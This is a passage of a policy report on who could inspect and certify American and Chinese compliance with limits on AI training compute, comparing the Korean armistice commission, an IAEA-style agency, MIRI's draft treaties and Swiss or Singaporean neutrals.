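The commission had ten teams at fixed ports of entry, five in the North and five in the South, and ten mobile teams to investigate suspected violations elsewhere. Each team had officers from both pairs of countries. In the North, the teams had to give two hours' notice of inspections and could not see original documents. At one railway station, they checked about four trains a week, and the contents always matched North Korea's reports exactly. The head of the Swedish delegation recorded that an inspection at another station found many boxes of apples.

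Sweden described the commission's design faults to the United Nations in December 1954 (UN General Assembly, *First Committee, 738th Meeting*, 1954). It complained that two members could block the other two, so the commission often failed to send out a mobile team. Three of the five northern ports were also inactive, and four railways crossed the Chinese border at places where the armistice allowed no permanent team.

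These faults worked together in October 1953, when the United Nations Command asked the commission to investigate a report that North Korea had smuggled in crated fighter aircraft and taken them to Uiju airfield. The Polish and Czechoslovak members delayed the visit. When a team arrived, it found no crates, and the base commander refused to show the flight records that might have revealed when the aircraft came. Poland and Czechoslovakia wanted to report that the aircraft had been there since the war, but Sweden and Switzerland refused, and the commission reported nothing.

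A fifth member could have broken such ties. In December 1955, the Soviet ambassador to North Korea noted a second-hand report, which he attributed to the Chinese ambassador, that Switzerland favoured adding one (Ivanov 1955, *Journal of Soviet Ambassador to the DPRK V. I. Ivanov*). The same four countries had served on a commission for prisoners of war, with India as chair and fifth member, which finished its work in about six months. However, those prisoners were in known camps, so the commission had an easier task than finding aircraft that a government wants to hide.

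The southern side obstructed the commission too. From April 1954, it imposed restrictions like those in the North. Around the new year, South Korea's police chief urged the Polish and Czechoslovak members to leave because nobody could guarantee their safety. In August 1955, South Korea ordered all the teams out, and the four members jointly refused, according to the New Zealand Press Association's *South Korean Ultimatum*.

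By then, American commanders had concluded that the inspections hurt only their own side. In a secret memorandum, the Joint Chiefs of Staff (1954) wrote that the Polish and Czechoslovak members were using large staffs to collect intelligence in the South, while the North evaded inspection. Charles University's *Neutral Nations Supervisory Commission and Repatriation Commission* offers some support for this from the other side. It says Czechoslovakia treated the early mission as ideological warfare, although the Czechoslovaks complained in internal reports that North Korea gave them false information.

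The memorandum also criticised Sweden and Switzerland for supporting a rule that a replacement aircraft must match the old one in type, model and series. The American commander thought this rule would ruin his air force. The Joint Chiefs suggested that the two countries might not understand combat aviation. That may have been true, but Sweden and Switzerland had also ruled against the side that nominated them, which neutrals sometimes have to do. The US government then tried to persuade both countries to leave the commission, and both refused.

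On 31 May 1956, the United Nations Command suspended the inspections in the South. It called this a "remedial step" against a party that had broken its side of a contract, according to the U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note*. Within two weeks, all the teams had withdrawn to the demilitarised zone, and a year later the Command also dropped the limits on new weapons. Jonsson cites the South Korean scholar Kim Bo-Young's view that the United States ended the inspections to bring in modern weapons, including nuclear-capable missiles. The North did obstruct the inspections, but this also gave Washington a convenient reason to stop inspections it no longer wanted.

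The commission remained in Korea without inspecting anything. Both sides came to value its presence as a sign that the armistice still held.

### When a neutral is worth having

A government is more likely to believe its own inspectors than a neutral's, which favors mutual inspection unless the neutral offers some other advantage. The most obvious one is secrecy, which matters when an inspector must see far more than the rival needs to know, as with the job logs in the example task. If the claim is only that chips have not left a building, the two countries could watch each other's gates without a neutral.

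A neutral inspector can also persuade third countries. If American inspectors accused China of cheating, other governments would have to decide whether to believe Washington, as they did over the Russian missile in 2018. They would be more likely to believe a trusted outsider, but that outsider would have to be able to reach a finding. The Korean commission could not, because each side chose half of its members and the host decided what they saw. A certifier would need a way to break ties and the right to choose which records to check.

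It would also need a way to start an investigation without waiting for an accusation. Andersson Sundén and colleagues observe that states have tended not to demand challenge inspections when the suspect had a powerful protector. The United States and China are powerful enough to protect themselves, so other members of a treaty might hesitate to accuse either. In the new AI inspectorate that Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose, unusual patterns of chip use would trigger an inspection automatically. Continuous monitoring suits institutions, which use cameras, seals and other remote equipment at eight to nine times the rate of party-on-party inspectors in the Alva Myrdal data. Such equipment would also shorten the reporting delay in the example task.

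None of this helps if the governments lose interest before the certifier is ready. By late 2001, four US energy secretaries and three Russian ministers had supervised the Trilateral Initiative, and later governments had no obligation to continue it. Mayhew describes how nobody develops verification methods while governments don't want an agreement, so no methods are ready when they do. The scientists who kept working on the plutonium box until 2010 showed a way to avoid this. American and Chinese engineers could likewise build and test equipment for checking chip records before either government agrees to let inspectors in.

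## Could a new agency modelled on the IAEA do it?

A new agency modelled on the IAEA could certify AI programs in the United States and China, but both countries would have to give it rights that neither has ever given the IAEA. The IAEA conducts most of its inspections in countries that have renounced nuclear weapons. In the United States and China, it can inspect only what the two governments choose to open to it.

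### What the new agency would copy

People who call for "an IAEA for AI" usually want to copy four things:

- a founding treaty, like the Statute that governments agreed for the IAEA in 1956
- a governing board, which at the IAEA has 35 member countries, including those most advanced in nuclear technology
- a professional inspectorate, whose staff work for the agency and not for their home governments
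- an agreement with each inspected state, which sets out what the inspectors may see

The IAEA reviews each country's nuclear program about once a year by comparing the government's reports with inspectors' findings on site and information from open sources and other governments (Krawec 2026, *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*). For example, each site must submit an itemised list of its nuclear material, which the agency checks against its own measurements to see whether any is missing. A certifier in the example task would make the same check using chip-hours instead of kilograms.

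Krawec assessed how easily 24 of the IAEA's tools could be adapted to AI. A public database of news, patents and shipping records about AI could start soon, because independent researchers could build it without anyone's permission. A full inventory of the hardware in each data centre would be more useful to a certifier, but Krawec rates it hard to achieve for now because no central body has the power to demand one.

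### Who wants one

In May 2023, OpenAI's leaders proposed an agency of this kind to inspect AI projects above a certain size and require audits. UN Secretary-General António Guterres welcomed the idea the following month.

The appeals of 2026 were broader and mostly less specific. In September, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic urged UN members to cooperate on safety standards (Slashdot, *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs Urge UN Countries to Cooperate on AI Safety Standards*, 2026). The leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier AI and a "possible" international oversight body (Stanciuc, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, 2026). A diplomat running to succeed Guterres said that governments should regulate AI as they do nuclear weapons (Lrytas, *Kandidatė į JT vadoves*, 2026). In November, at a summit in Barbados, Guterres asked governments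 to create a framework by 2027, backed by independent and credible oversight (The Brussels Times, *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks*, 2026). An oversight body could be anything from a panel of advisers to a corps of inspectors, so those who support these appeals do not necessarily support an IAEA for AI.

The IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, is sceptical. In July 2026 he told the Russian state news agency RIA Novosti that algorithms are too complex for anyone to track what is happening in Russia, China and the United States, let alone govern it. He would rather work with the leading companies to secure minimum guarantees, as the IAEA does with Russia's state nuclear company, Rosatom.

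### The IAEA in the United States and China

The IAEA does not certify the American or Chinese nuclear weapons programs. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires countries without nuclear weapons to place all their nuclear material under IAEA inspection, but it does not require this of the five nuclear powers it recognises. Those five have "voluntary-offer agreements" instead.

The American agreement dates from 1977 and took effect in 1980. The United States gives the IAEA a list of nuclear facilities, excluding any with direct significance for national security. The agency chooses which listed sites to inspect, and the United States may add or remove facilities at will. China's agreement, in force since 1989, covers only the peaceful facilities that China designates. In both countries, inspectors check that the material they monitor stays in place unless the agreement allows its removal.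 They don't count warheads or visit weapons plants, and they can't determine how much material exists elsewhere in the country.

President Lyndon Johnson made the American offer in 1967 because other industrial countries complained that inspections would put their nuclear companies at a disadvantage. The offer showed that American companies would accept the same burden, but it was not meant to reassure a rival about American weapons.

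An AI agency could start with similar agreements, which would probably be the easiest kind to negotiate. They might be enough for the example task, because it concerns a site that the state has already declared. The state would have to give up the right to take the site off the list during the quarter, much as the Trilateral Initiative's planned agreements would have stopped governments from withdrawing plutonium. But voluntary offers would not help rule out a training run at a site that was never on the list.

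The IAEA's arrangement with Taiwan may be a more useful precedent, because most advanced AI chips are made there. Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but the agency inspects Taiwan's nuclear sites under a three-way agreement with the United States. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* suggests a similar arrangement for inspecting chip factories. China, which claims Taiwan, would have to tolerate it.

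### Are chips enough like uranium?

Critics say uranium is a poor analogy for software. Vadim Kozyulin, a researcher at the Russian foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy, told the news site Lenta.ru in October 2026 that an AI version of the IAEA was unlikely because AI's spread is so hard to control. A thief can copy a model's weights in hours and leave the original in place, which is impossible with plutonium.

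Supporters reply that the agency would watch the chips and the data centres, which are as physical as a reactor. This is a good answer for the example task of checking how much computation a site has done. Watching hardware doesn't help once a model exists, because someone can run a stolen copy on far fewer chips than it took to train the model.

Chips are harder to police than uranium. Enrichment leaves tiny particles on surfaces, which inspectors can collect with a cloth long after the work has stopped. A chip keeps no lasting trace of the calculations it has run. An inspector who arrives after a training run would have to rely on logs and meters, which the host may have altered, so inspectors would learn less from occasional visits than they do at a nuclear plant.

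A limit on AI computation would also go out of date. The IAEA has for decades used eight kilograms of plutonium as the amount from which a country could make a bomb. For AI, *An International Agreement* cites an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of about three each year. If that continued, a model as capable as one trained with 10²⁶ FLOP today would need about 3.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP next year and 1.1 × 10²⁵ the year after. The site in the example task, which would need 29 days for today's run, could finish next year's in about ten days and the following year's in about three. The agency would have to keep lowering its limit, and the United States and China could argue about the new number each time.

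Andersson Sundén and colleagues raise the related problem that an AI inspector may have to judge whether a capability is dangerous, because the same chips can train a medical model or a cyberweapon. A chemical inspector only has to establish whether the nerve agent sarin is present, because it has no civilian use. An AI certifier can avoid judging danger by checking only the size of training runs, but then it can't tell a harmless large run from a harmful one.

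### A draft treaty with its own inspectors

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian research group, has drafted two versions of a founding treaty. MIRI expects superintelligent AI to cause human extinction if anyone builds it soon, so it wants to halt development of more capable AI. Governments could also use its inspection rules for a milder agreement.

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would create an International Superintelligence Agency. Countries would have 120 days to move every group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s (worth about $500,000) into declared facilities. They would have to update their chip registers at least every 90 days and give the agency 14 days' notice before moving any chips. The agency would track new chips from the factory to the data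 centre.

The agency would continuously monitor chip use at declared sites, using inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, and measurements of power and network traffic. It could also rerun declared jobs in its own facility. If these methods could not give enough assurance, the operator would have to switch the chips off.

MIRI's draft needs such strict monitoring because its limit is low. It bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, a hundredth of the example task's limit of 10²⁶. The example site could finish a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in about seven hours, so weekly visits would be useless. With the higher limit, the same monitoring would be more than adequate, and the agency could probably manage with fewer people on site.

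For suspected secret sites, the draft provides challenge inspections. A country can request one, or the agency's analysts can prompt it. If Anyone Builds It's *Article X* sets out the procedure:

1. A majority of the agency's 15-member Executive Council approves the inspection.
2. The host must open the site within 24 hours. Meanwhile, officials may watch the site and search people and vehicles that leave.
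3. The agency sends a team of its own staff, whom both the accused country and the country that asked for the inspection have approved.
4. The team tells the council only what bears on the treaty.

Each country would face at most 20 challenge inspections a year, unless a majority of the council changed the number.

Joint approval of the team should make its report harder to dismiss, because the accused country has already accepted the people who wrote it. But that country could also delay an inspection by withholding approval. In 2023 Iran barred several of the IAEA's most experienced inspectors, which was within its rights. MIRI proposes keeping lists of inspectors approved in advance, but a country could still keep the best specialists off the list.

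With a day's notice, a country could erase logs but could not remove 10,000 chips unseen. The cap of 20 visits seems generous if the other side's intelligence is good, because even if the cheating country had spread the forbidden run over ten hidden sites, the agency could visit each one twice. If the intelligence were poor and the agency had to choose among hundreds of ordinary buildings, 20 visits would rule out very little.

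MIRI's second version, published in November 2025 as *An International Agreement*, is much closer to party-on-party inspection. The United States and China would initially be the council's only members, and both would have to approve any challenge inspection. For permitted training runs above 10²² FLOP, inspectors from both countries would have to be present and give written approval. The technical body would pass everything it learned, unfiltered, to both governments.

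That version may be more realistic, since it rests on MIRI's belief that the US and China will insist on reaching their own conclusions. But the technical body would no longer be a neutral intermediary, because it couldn't withhold one country's information from the other. The website draft protects secrets better, because its agency would share information about a declared training run only if it found a violation.

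### Alarms instead of accusations

Andersson Sundén and colleagues also want a new inspectorate and advise against giving the job to the IAEA. They would model the institution on the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague, mainly because of how it involves private industry. They would model the technology on that of the body preparing for a worldwide ban on nuclear tests, which has a network of 337 monitoring facilities.

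The proposed design has three layers. The first is a monitoring network that would continuously collect data on electricity use, chip exports and cloud computing, along with any records that operators volunteer. The second is on-site inspection, with routine visits to the most important facilities and extra visits when a country asks or the data look odd. The third is a challenge inspection, which abnormal chip use would trigger without any government having to make an accusation.

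The first layer would probably miss a careful cheat in the example task. Someone who diverted 32,000 of the 100,000 chips from ordinary jobs would hardly change the site's electricity use. Export records would show that the chips had arrived, but not what they were doing. The operator's own job records would be the most useful evidence, but a cheat would not volunteer them, so the treaty would have to make them compulsory, as MIRI's draft does with declarations of chip use.

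With compulsory records, an automatic alarm could work well. It could go off when unexplained jobs had used 10% of the site's quarterly total of 218 million chip-hours. If every other job were accounted for, a run on all 100,000 chips would set off the alarm after about nine days, with about 20 days of the run left. A slower run on 32,000 chips would set it off after about four weeks, with two months left. This answers Daley's objection that a certifier might report a run only after the model exists.

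The 10% setting is difficult to choose. A lower setting might trigger an inspection for every badly recorded maintenance job, while a higher one gives a cheat more time. Andersson Sundén and colleagues leave the calibration of these alarms for later work. The United States and China would need to agree on it before the treaty took effect, because neither would want to negotiate after its own alarm had gone off.

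An AI agency would still depend on American and Chinese satellites and intelligence to find hidden sites. In the Alva Myrdal data, all ten clauses that forbid interference with such surveillance come from two-party treaties, so the researchers think such a clause would be new in a multilateral treaty. *An International Agreement* cites similar language in the 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which is multilateral, so the idea is less novel than the data suggest.

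### Who would control it?

The rules for approving a challenge inspection show how much power each design would give the accused.

| Body or design | Who decides | Rule for a suspected site | Could the accused power block it alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPCW | Council of 41 countries | The inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the council object within 12 hours | No |
| MIRI's website draft | Council of 15 countries | A majority must approve | No |
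| MIRI's 2025 paper | The United States and China at first | Both must approve | Yes |

The OPCW's rule is the strongest, but no government requested a challenge inspection in the chemical weapons treaty's first 28 years because governments feared the political consequences. Their reluctance is a good argument for the automatic alarm.

In MIRI's website draft, the five permanent members of the UN Security Council would have permanent seats but no vetoes. To stop a challenge inspection, the United States or China would need seven other members to withhold their votes. A superpower can put a lot of pressure on small countries, so this safeguard is less secure than it looks. Both powers might also refuse to join an agency in which they could be outvoted. Beijing might mind less than Washington, since every country would have a vote in the agency's general conference and China says it wants developing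 countries to have more say.

Funding would give each power another way to put pressure on the agency. The website draft divides costs roughly as the UN does. For 2025 to 2027, the UN assesses the United States at 22% of its regular budget and China at about 20%, so the two countries under inspection would pay over two fifths of the agency's costs. If either withheld its share after an unwelcome finding, the agency would have to cut its work. Payment several years in advance would reduce that risk.

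The director would need support from two thirds of the council (ten of its 15 members). Neither power could block a candidate without five allies, but a director whom one of them distrusted would struggle. Grossi faces this problem in his campaign to lead the UN. He came second in a Security Council straw poll in November 2026, but analysts doubt that China or Russia will back someone they see as close to Washington, and Iran accuses him of partisanship (Al Jazeera's *Rafael Grossi is eyeing the UN’s top job* (2026)). Whether or not this is fair to Grossi, a certifier's director who hoped for another post might be tempted to please the governments that could provide it. A single long term and a ban on seeking other international posts would reduce this temptation.

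The two powers might also try to suppress a finding after the inspection. If the IAEA's board finds that a country has broken its agreement, it reports the matter to the Security Council, where the United States and China can veto any penalty, though the accusation still becomes known. An AI agency could go further by sending its quarterly statement to both governments at the same moment, before any vote, so that neither could stop the other from reading it.

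MIRI's website draft would attach much heavier consequences to violations. The council could recommend "Protective Actions", which may include cyberattacks and military strikes on AI hardware. Few governments would accept inspectors whose report might be used to authorise an attack on their territory. An agency meant to reassure two nuclear powers about each other would do better to report only the facts.

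### Finding and keeping the inspectors

International inspectorates are small. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the OPCW's enforcement staff at about 100 people. The IAEA carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities, or a little over two per facility.

An AI agency's workload would depend on how widely countries spread their chips. If the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips were all kept at sites of 10,000 each, the agency would have about 2,000 sites to watch, which is not far more than the IAEA has. If owners kept them in groups of 20, there would be about a million sites. MIRI's draft therefore allows the agency to make countries concentrate their chips in fewer places. This would help inspectors, but an enemy would need to hit fewer targets, so militaries would probably resist it.

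Recruiting inspectors may be harder than handling the workload. According to Andersson Sundén and colleagues, inspectors at the IAEA and the OPCW earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while a senior engineer working on frontier AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million. Nuclear and chemical inspectors have fewer well-paid alternatives than AI inspectors would, since AI companies would want to hire anyone skilled enough to inspect them.

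Governments could afford the salaries. One hundred engineers at $500,000 each would cost $50 million a year. At MIRI's price for H100s, the 100,000 chips in the example task would cost about $3 billion, so a year's salaries would be less than 2% of the price of one site's chips. The obstacle is that governments would have to let some of the agency's engineers earn several times as much as its director. They might accept this for a small group who examine code and job records, and pay ordinary salaries to the inspectors who count chips and read meters.

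The OPCW also limits most staff to seven years, which Andersson Sundén and colleagues blame for a loss of expertise. In an AI agency, a similar limit would cause a second problem, because staff who had read one company's records would soon be looking for work at another. Longer contracts and a paid waiting period before joining a developer would be worth the expense.

### Secrets and the right of entry

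If both countries ratified a treaty and wrote it into their own laws, the agency would have a firmer legal right to enter than any other candidate. Its security would depend on how much it collected. MIRI's website draft lets the agency request copies of a model during and after training, so a spy who broke into the agency could steal weights from both countries at once. The example task requires only job records, meter readings and some reruns, so the agency should leave everything else with the host, especially since international agencies have been breached before.

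Even a secure agency can lose access if the host thinks it helps an enemy. After Israel and the United States attacked Iran in June 2025, Tehran refused to let the IAEA into its nuclear facilities, saying that the agency would pass secrets to the attackers, according to The Jerusalem Post. Iran was also offended that the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, had not condemned the attacks more forcefully. If someone bombed a data centre that an AI agency had recently inspected, the host would probably conclude that the agency was helping the attackers.

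### How long would it take?

Comparable inspectorates have usually taken many years to start work.

| Inspectorate | First major proposal | Legal basis agreed | First inspection | Time from proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA | December 1953 | October 1956 | 1962 | About 8 years |
| OPCW | April 1984 | January 1993 | June 1997 | About 13 years |
| American and Soviet missile inspectors | November 1981 | December 1987 | July 1988 | Under 7 years |
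| UN and IAEA inspectors in Iraq | April 1991 | April 1991 | May 1991 | About 6 weeks |

The dates of the first proposals are debatable, since diplomats had discussed chemical weapons long before the United States presented a draft treaty in 1984. The Iraqi case shows that inspectors can start quickly when political conditions allow, but the Security Council imposed those inspections on a country that had just lost a war, and nobody could impose them on the United States or China.

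Eight years would be far too slow for AI. Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate that AI capabilities change on a cycle of 6 to 24 months, so the technology would go through between 4 and 16 cycles before the first inspection. The rules would also need constant revision, unlike those for chemical weapons inspectors, who still largely follow procedures from 1997 because the weapons have changed little. To allow faster revision, MIRI's website draft lets the director change the training limit immediately in an emergency, for 30 days, after which the council must approve the change. That might work technically, but it would let one official halt projects worth billions of dollars.

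Most of the delay comes from negotiation, and governments can shorten the rest by preparing early. When countries signed the chemical weapons treaty in 1993, they created a commission to recruit and train inspectors. The treaty took effect in April 1997, and inspections began within about six weeks. An AI commission could hire engineers and practise inspections at a volunteer's data centre while governments were still completing the treaty.

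However, even a well-prepared agency would still need governments' consent. The commission for the nuclear test ban treaty has been working since 1997 and has built most of its monitoring network, but it still has no right to inspect because the treaty has not taken effect. The United States and China have signed the treaty but not ratified it.

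## Could Switzerland, Singapore or another neutral state do it?

Switzerland or Singapore could host a certifier of AI programs and supply some of the inspectors. Either would find it much harder to certify American and Chinese programs in its own name, because both countries depend on trade with the two powers and neither has a record of telling one great power whether another has kept a promise.

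### Hosting, inspecting and certifying

A state can host the work by providing the building, visas, police protection and legal immunity while other people do the checking. It can also lend experts to a body that several governments control. Or it can certify the programs itself, which means reaching a finding and signing it. Only in this last role would it have to announce the result if it couldn't confirm what Washington or Beijing had declared.

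Neutral states have mostly been hosts and messengers. Switzerland calls this work its "good offices". The Swiss foreign ministry's *Switzerland takes on protecting power mandate for Mexico and Ecuador* (FDFA, 2024) uses the term for hosting conferences, helping adversaries talk, and representing one state in another. When two states break off relations, Switzerland can act as a "protecting power", handling consular work and keeping a channel open between them. It held seven such mandates in June 2024, and it accepts one only if all the parties agree.

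Switzerland has represented the United States in Iran since 1980. Reuters' *US-Iran diplomatic channel remains open, Switzerland says* (2026) reports that on 2 March 2026, two days after the United States and Israel began bombing Iran, the Swiss foreign ministry said its channel between Washington and Tehran was still working in both directions. Enemies evidently trust Switzerland to deliver messages in wartime, but that role doesn't require it to check whether the messages are true, as certification would.

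Geneva also has a good record as a meeting place for the United States and China. It hosted their first official AI talks in May 2024 and their trade talks a year later. The Diplomat's *Thank Switzerland for the China-US Tariff Truce. Then Copy Its Playbook* (2025) describes how Switzerland worked to bring about the trade talks. The Swiss president went to Washington, the foreign minister went to Beijing, and Swiss leaders met each delegation separately to settle the agenda. Geneva will host the next global AI summit on 21 and 22 June 2027, according to BAKOM's *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026).

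Even in diplomacy, states other than Switzerland increasingly do the harder work of mediation. When American and Iranian officials met in Geneva in February 2026, Oman mediated and Switzerland hosted. China brokered the 2023 agreement between Iran and Saudi Arabia without Switzerland, although the Swiss had represented each country's interests in the other. Swissinfo's *As Middle East conflict rages, Swiss tradition of uniting adversaries is changing* (2026) reports both cases and quotes a Swiss politician who admits that China "carries more weight".

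Switzerland has supplied inspectors less often. It did so in the Korean commission, and its Spiez Laboratory analyses samples for the chemical weapons inspectorate, the OPCW, which issues the report. The laboratory was still drawn into politics in 2018, when Russia's foreign minister quoted what he said were its confidential results on the poisoning of a former Russian spy in England and used them to attack the OPCW's findings.

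### A Swiss plan to monitor Russian trade

In 2011, Georgia and Russia signed an agreement that gave Switzerland a role close to that of a certifier. Georgia could block Russia from joining the World Trade Organization, and it wanted outsiders to monitor the goods moving between Russia and two regions that had broken away from Georgia. Russia, which recognised the regions as independent, accepted monitoring on three trade routes. The agreement identified the routes by map coordinates so that neither side had to say which country the regions belonged to.

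Civil.ge's *Georgia-Russia WTO Deal in Details* sets out the terms:

- Switzerland consults both governments and then chooses a private inspection company, which answers to Switzerland.
- Georgia and Russia each hire the company and pay yearly into a fund that Switzerland administers.
- The company may not use Georgian or Russian citizens for its main tasks.
- The company audits customs data and watches cargo checks at the ends of each route. Both governments track the cargo with electronic seals and satellite positioning.
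- A committee of the three countries handles disputes. After a month without agreement, a dispute can go to binding arbitration.

Most of these terms would suit the example task, though inspectors would check chip-hours instead of cargo. Switzerland would choose an auditing company, ban American and Chinese citizens from its inspection team, and hold the money so that neither power could stop paying after a bad report. Arbitration would also break the kind of tie that paralysed the Korean commission.

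However, the plan took years to prepare. Switzerland helped choose SGS, a Geneva inspection company, and the parties signed the last documents only in 2018, according to the FDFA's *Switzerland's Good Offices* (2019). By February 2019, more than seven years after the agreement, monitoring had still not begun.

The two governments disagreed about what they had signed. JAMnews' *why the monitoring of goods through Abkhazia, South Ossetia is so contentious* explains that Georgia understood the plan as monitoring, which can happen anywhere on a journey. Russia understood it as customs inspection, which happens at a state border and would imply that the regions were not part of Georgia. The governments had never published the text, so newspapers and politicians on each side could describe it as they liked. The United States and China already use different names for their AI talks, and a Swiss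 mandate that left "training run" undefined could lead to the same kind of disagreement.

### What Swiss neutrality covers

Swiss neutrality is a legal status as well as a reputation. The main rules come from two Hague conventions of 1907. A neutral state must stay out of wars between other states, give the warring parties no military support and keep them from using its territory. If it restricts private exports of military goods, it must restrict them equally for both sides. A permanently neutral state also has duties in peacetime, such as not joining a military alliance and not letting foreign powers base troops there.

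The law of neutrality applies only to armed conflicts between states that reach a certain length and intensity, according to *droit de la neutralité, politique de neutralité et pratique de la neutralité* (FDFA, 2026). It would not oblige Switzerland to treat the United States and China alike in a peacetime dispute over AI. Swiss impartiality would then be a policy, which a Swiss government can change.

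Switzerland adopted most of the European Union's sanctions after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. That August, it offered to represent Ukraine's interests in Moscow, and Russia refused on the grounds that the Swiss were no longer neutral. China would have reason to worry that, in a war over Taiwan, Switzerland would join sanctions against it just when both powers most needed a certifier.

On 27 September 2026, Swiss voters rejected a "neutrality initiative" by 70.15% to 29.85%, according to FDFA's *Neutrality* (2026). It would have written a stricter definition of neutrality into the constitution and banned sanctions on states at war, apart from UN sanctions and measures to stop others evading sanctions. Foreign minister Ignazio Cassis said the country would remain neutral and keep deciding on sanctions case by case, according to Xinhua's *Swiss voters reject initiative to tighten constitutional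 neutrality* (2026). This flexibility probably suits Washington better than Beijing. Still, a yes vote would not have made Switzerland a better inspector, and China negotiated in Geneva twice after the sanctions on Russia.

### The Crypto AG affair

In June 1970, the CIA and the West German intelligence service secretly bought Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold cipher machines to more than 120 governments. *Operation RUBICON* (2023), a legal study of the affair, describes how the company sold secure machines to American allies and rigged ones to other countries, so that American codebreakers could decrypt in seconds messages that might otherwise have taken months. The Germans left the partnership in the early 1990s, and the CIA stayed until 2018.

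Swiss intelligence officers had known since 1993 at the latest that foreign services were behind the company. A parliamentary inquiry (Swiss Parliament, 2020) found that they later cooperated with the Americans and benefited from the information. They did not tell the Swiss government until the end of 2019. The inquiry concluded that the government nonetheless shared responsibility for the exports for many years. It also criticised the intelligence service for playing down the affair when the service finally investigated.

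*Operation RUBICON* finds it unlikely that Switzerland broke the law of neutrality, unless the company sold or serviced rigged machines in Yugoslavia or Iraq around the wars of 1999 and 2003. The study considers the political damage more important, because the affair supports the view that Switzerland is neutral on the Western side.

China was not a victim because it suspected the company of Western ties and never bought from it, according to a Washington Post investigation reprinted in the Daily Herald. When the story broke in 2020, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson called the United States an "empire of hackers" and asked Washington for an explanation (Xinhua, *U.S. largest state actor of spying in cyberspace*, 2020). Chinese delegations have kept coming to Geneva, so the affair does not seem to have harmed Switzerland's standing as a host.

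The Crypto AG affair could do more harm to Switzerland as a certifier, because a certifier might bring meters and information barriers into Chinese data centres. Chinese security officials would have to accept sealed equipment from a country whose best-known sealed equipment was rigged by the CIA. They could reasonably insist on developing the equipment jointly, as in the Trilateral Initiative. Reassuring them about the inspectors would be harder, since Swiss intelligence kept the CIA's role secret from its own government for about 26 years.

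### Swiss engineers and machines

Switzerland has more technical ability than its size suggests. Two of its universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, worked with the national supercomputing centre in Lugano to train Apertus, a language model released in 2025. A Swiss official called the model "radically open" at a January 2026 meeting covered in Digital Watch's *Digital Embassies for Sovereign AI* (2026), because anyone can inspect its weights, training data and methods. The largest version has 70 billion parameters (individual weights) and learned from about 15 trillion tokens, or pieces of text. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, training took about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP:

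6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) ≈ 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

This is about 6% of the limit in the example task. The people who ran it have kept job logs, handled failures and accounted for chip-hours on a large machine, which is the experience a certifier needs.

The supercomputer in Lugano has more than 10,000 Nvidia chips, which could rerun a sample of the jobs that a state had declared. At the speeds assumed in the example task, rerunning 1% of the site's 218 million chip-hours would occupy about a tenth of the machine for three months. Even a small random sample could expose cheating. To hide the forbidden run, a cheat would have to disguise about 32% of the site's chip-hours as ordinary work. If the sampled jobs were of equal size, ten random picks would have about a 2% chance (0.68¹⁰) of missing all the false ones.

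Getting the jobs to Lugano is harder, because neither power would want to send its developers' code and data abroad. Switzerland is promoting "digital embassies", which are data centres where a foreign state controls its own data and the host country cannot look at it. This would protect American or Chinese code from the Swiss, but also keep Swiss inspectors out. A rerun site would need an arrangement that let both states check the machines without letting either copy the other's jobs. It might be simpler to send Swiss engineers to a rerun site inside the inspected country.

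Switzerland also has to compete with American developers for engineers. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have all opened offices in Zurich, and an engineer who hopes to work for one of them might hesitate to accuse it.

### Singapore

Singapore is non-aligned by policy, but no treaty makes it neutral, and it has close military ties with the United States. A 1990 agreement, renewed in 2019 until 2035, lets American forces use its air and naval bases. Singapore also trains with the Chinese military, though on a smaller scale. In 2022, it imposed its own sanctions on Russia.

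Singapore's main asset is that American and Chinese researchers and companies already work there. In April 2025, it brought together more than 100 participants from 11 countries to agree on priorities for AI safety research. They came from American developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, from Chinese institutions such as Tsinghua University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and from government-backed safety institutes. The resulting *Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* covers how to assess AI systems' risks, build trustworthy systems, and control them once they are running. It also argues that rivals can share some safety work without losing an advantage, much as competing aircraft makers share safety information.

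The Consensus is a rare case of American and Chinese specialists agreeing on a text about frontier AI, but their agreement was about what to study. The text commits no government to a limit and gives nobody a right to inspect, so it is better evidence for Singapore as a host than as a certifier.

Singapore's AI safety institute, which belongs to the international network of such institutes, could do some of the technical work. The government created it in 2024 from a research centre at Nanyang Technological University. Its experience is in testing models, so it would be more useful for checking a developer's test results than for verifying its chip-hours. Singapore's national language-model program, SEA-LION, has mostly adapted models from companies such as Google, Meta and Alibaba, so fewer people there have managed a very large training run from the start.

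US and Chinese AI companies have both expanded in Singapore. Ang (2026) reports in *Both U.S. and Chinese AI firms are setting up shop in Singapore* that OpenAI has promised to spend 300 million Singapore dollars ($234 million) there and that Tencent has increased its investment. A certifier in Singapore could recruit people who know how both countries' developers work. But the government would risk losing investment if it accused one of those developers.

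Neither power accepts that a company is independent just because it is based in Singapore. Manus, an AI company founded in China, moved its headquarters to Singapore in mid-2025 and sold itself to Meta for $2 billion that December. In April 2026, Beijing ordered the sale reversed because the company still had operations in China. Chinese companies also face limits on sending staff abroad. One executive told Ang that some of his Chinese customers' researchers had to inform the government before leaving the country. If Beijing applied such rules to a certifier, it could decide which Chinese specialists worked for the certifier.

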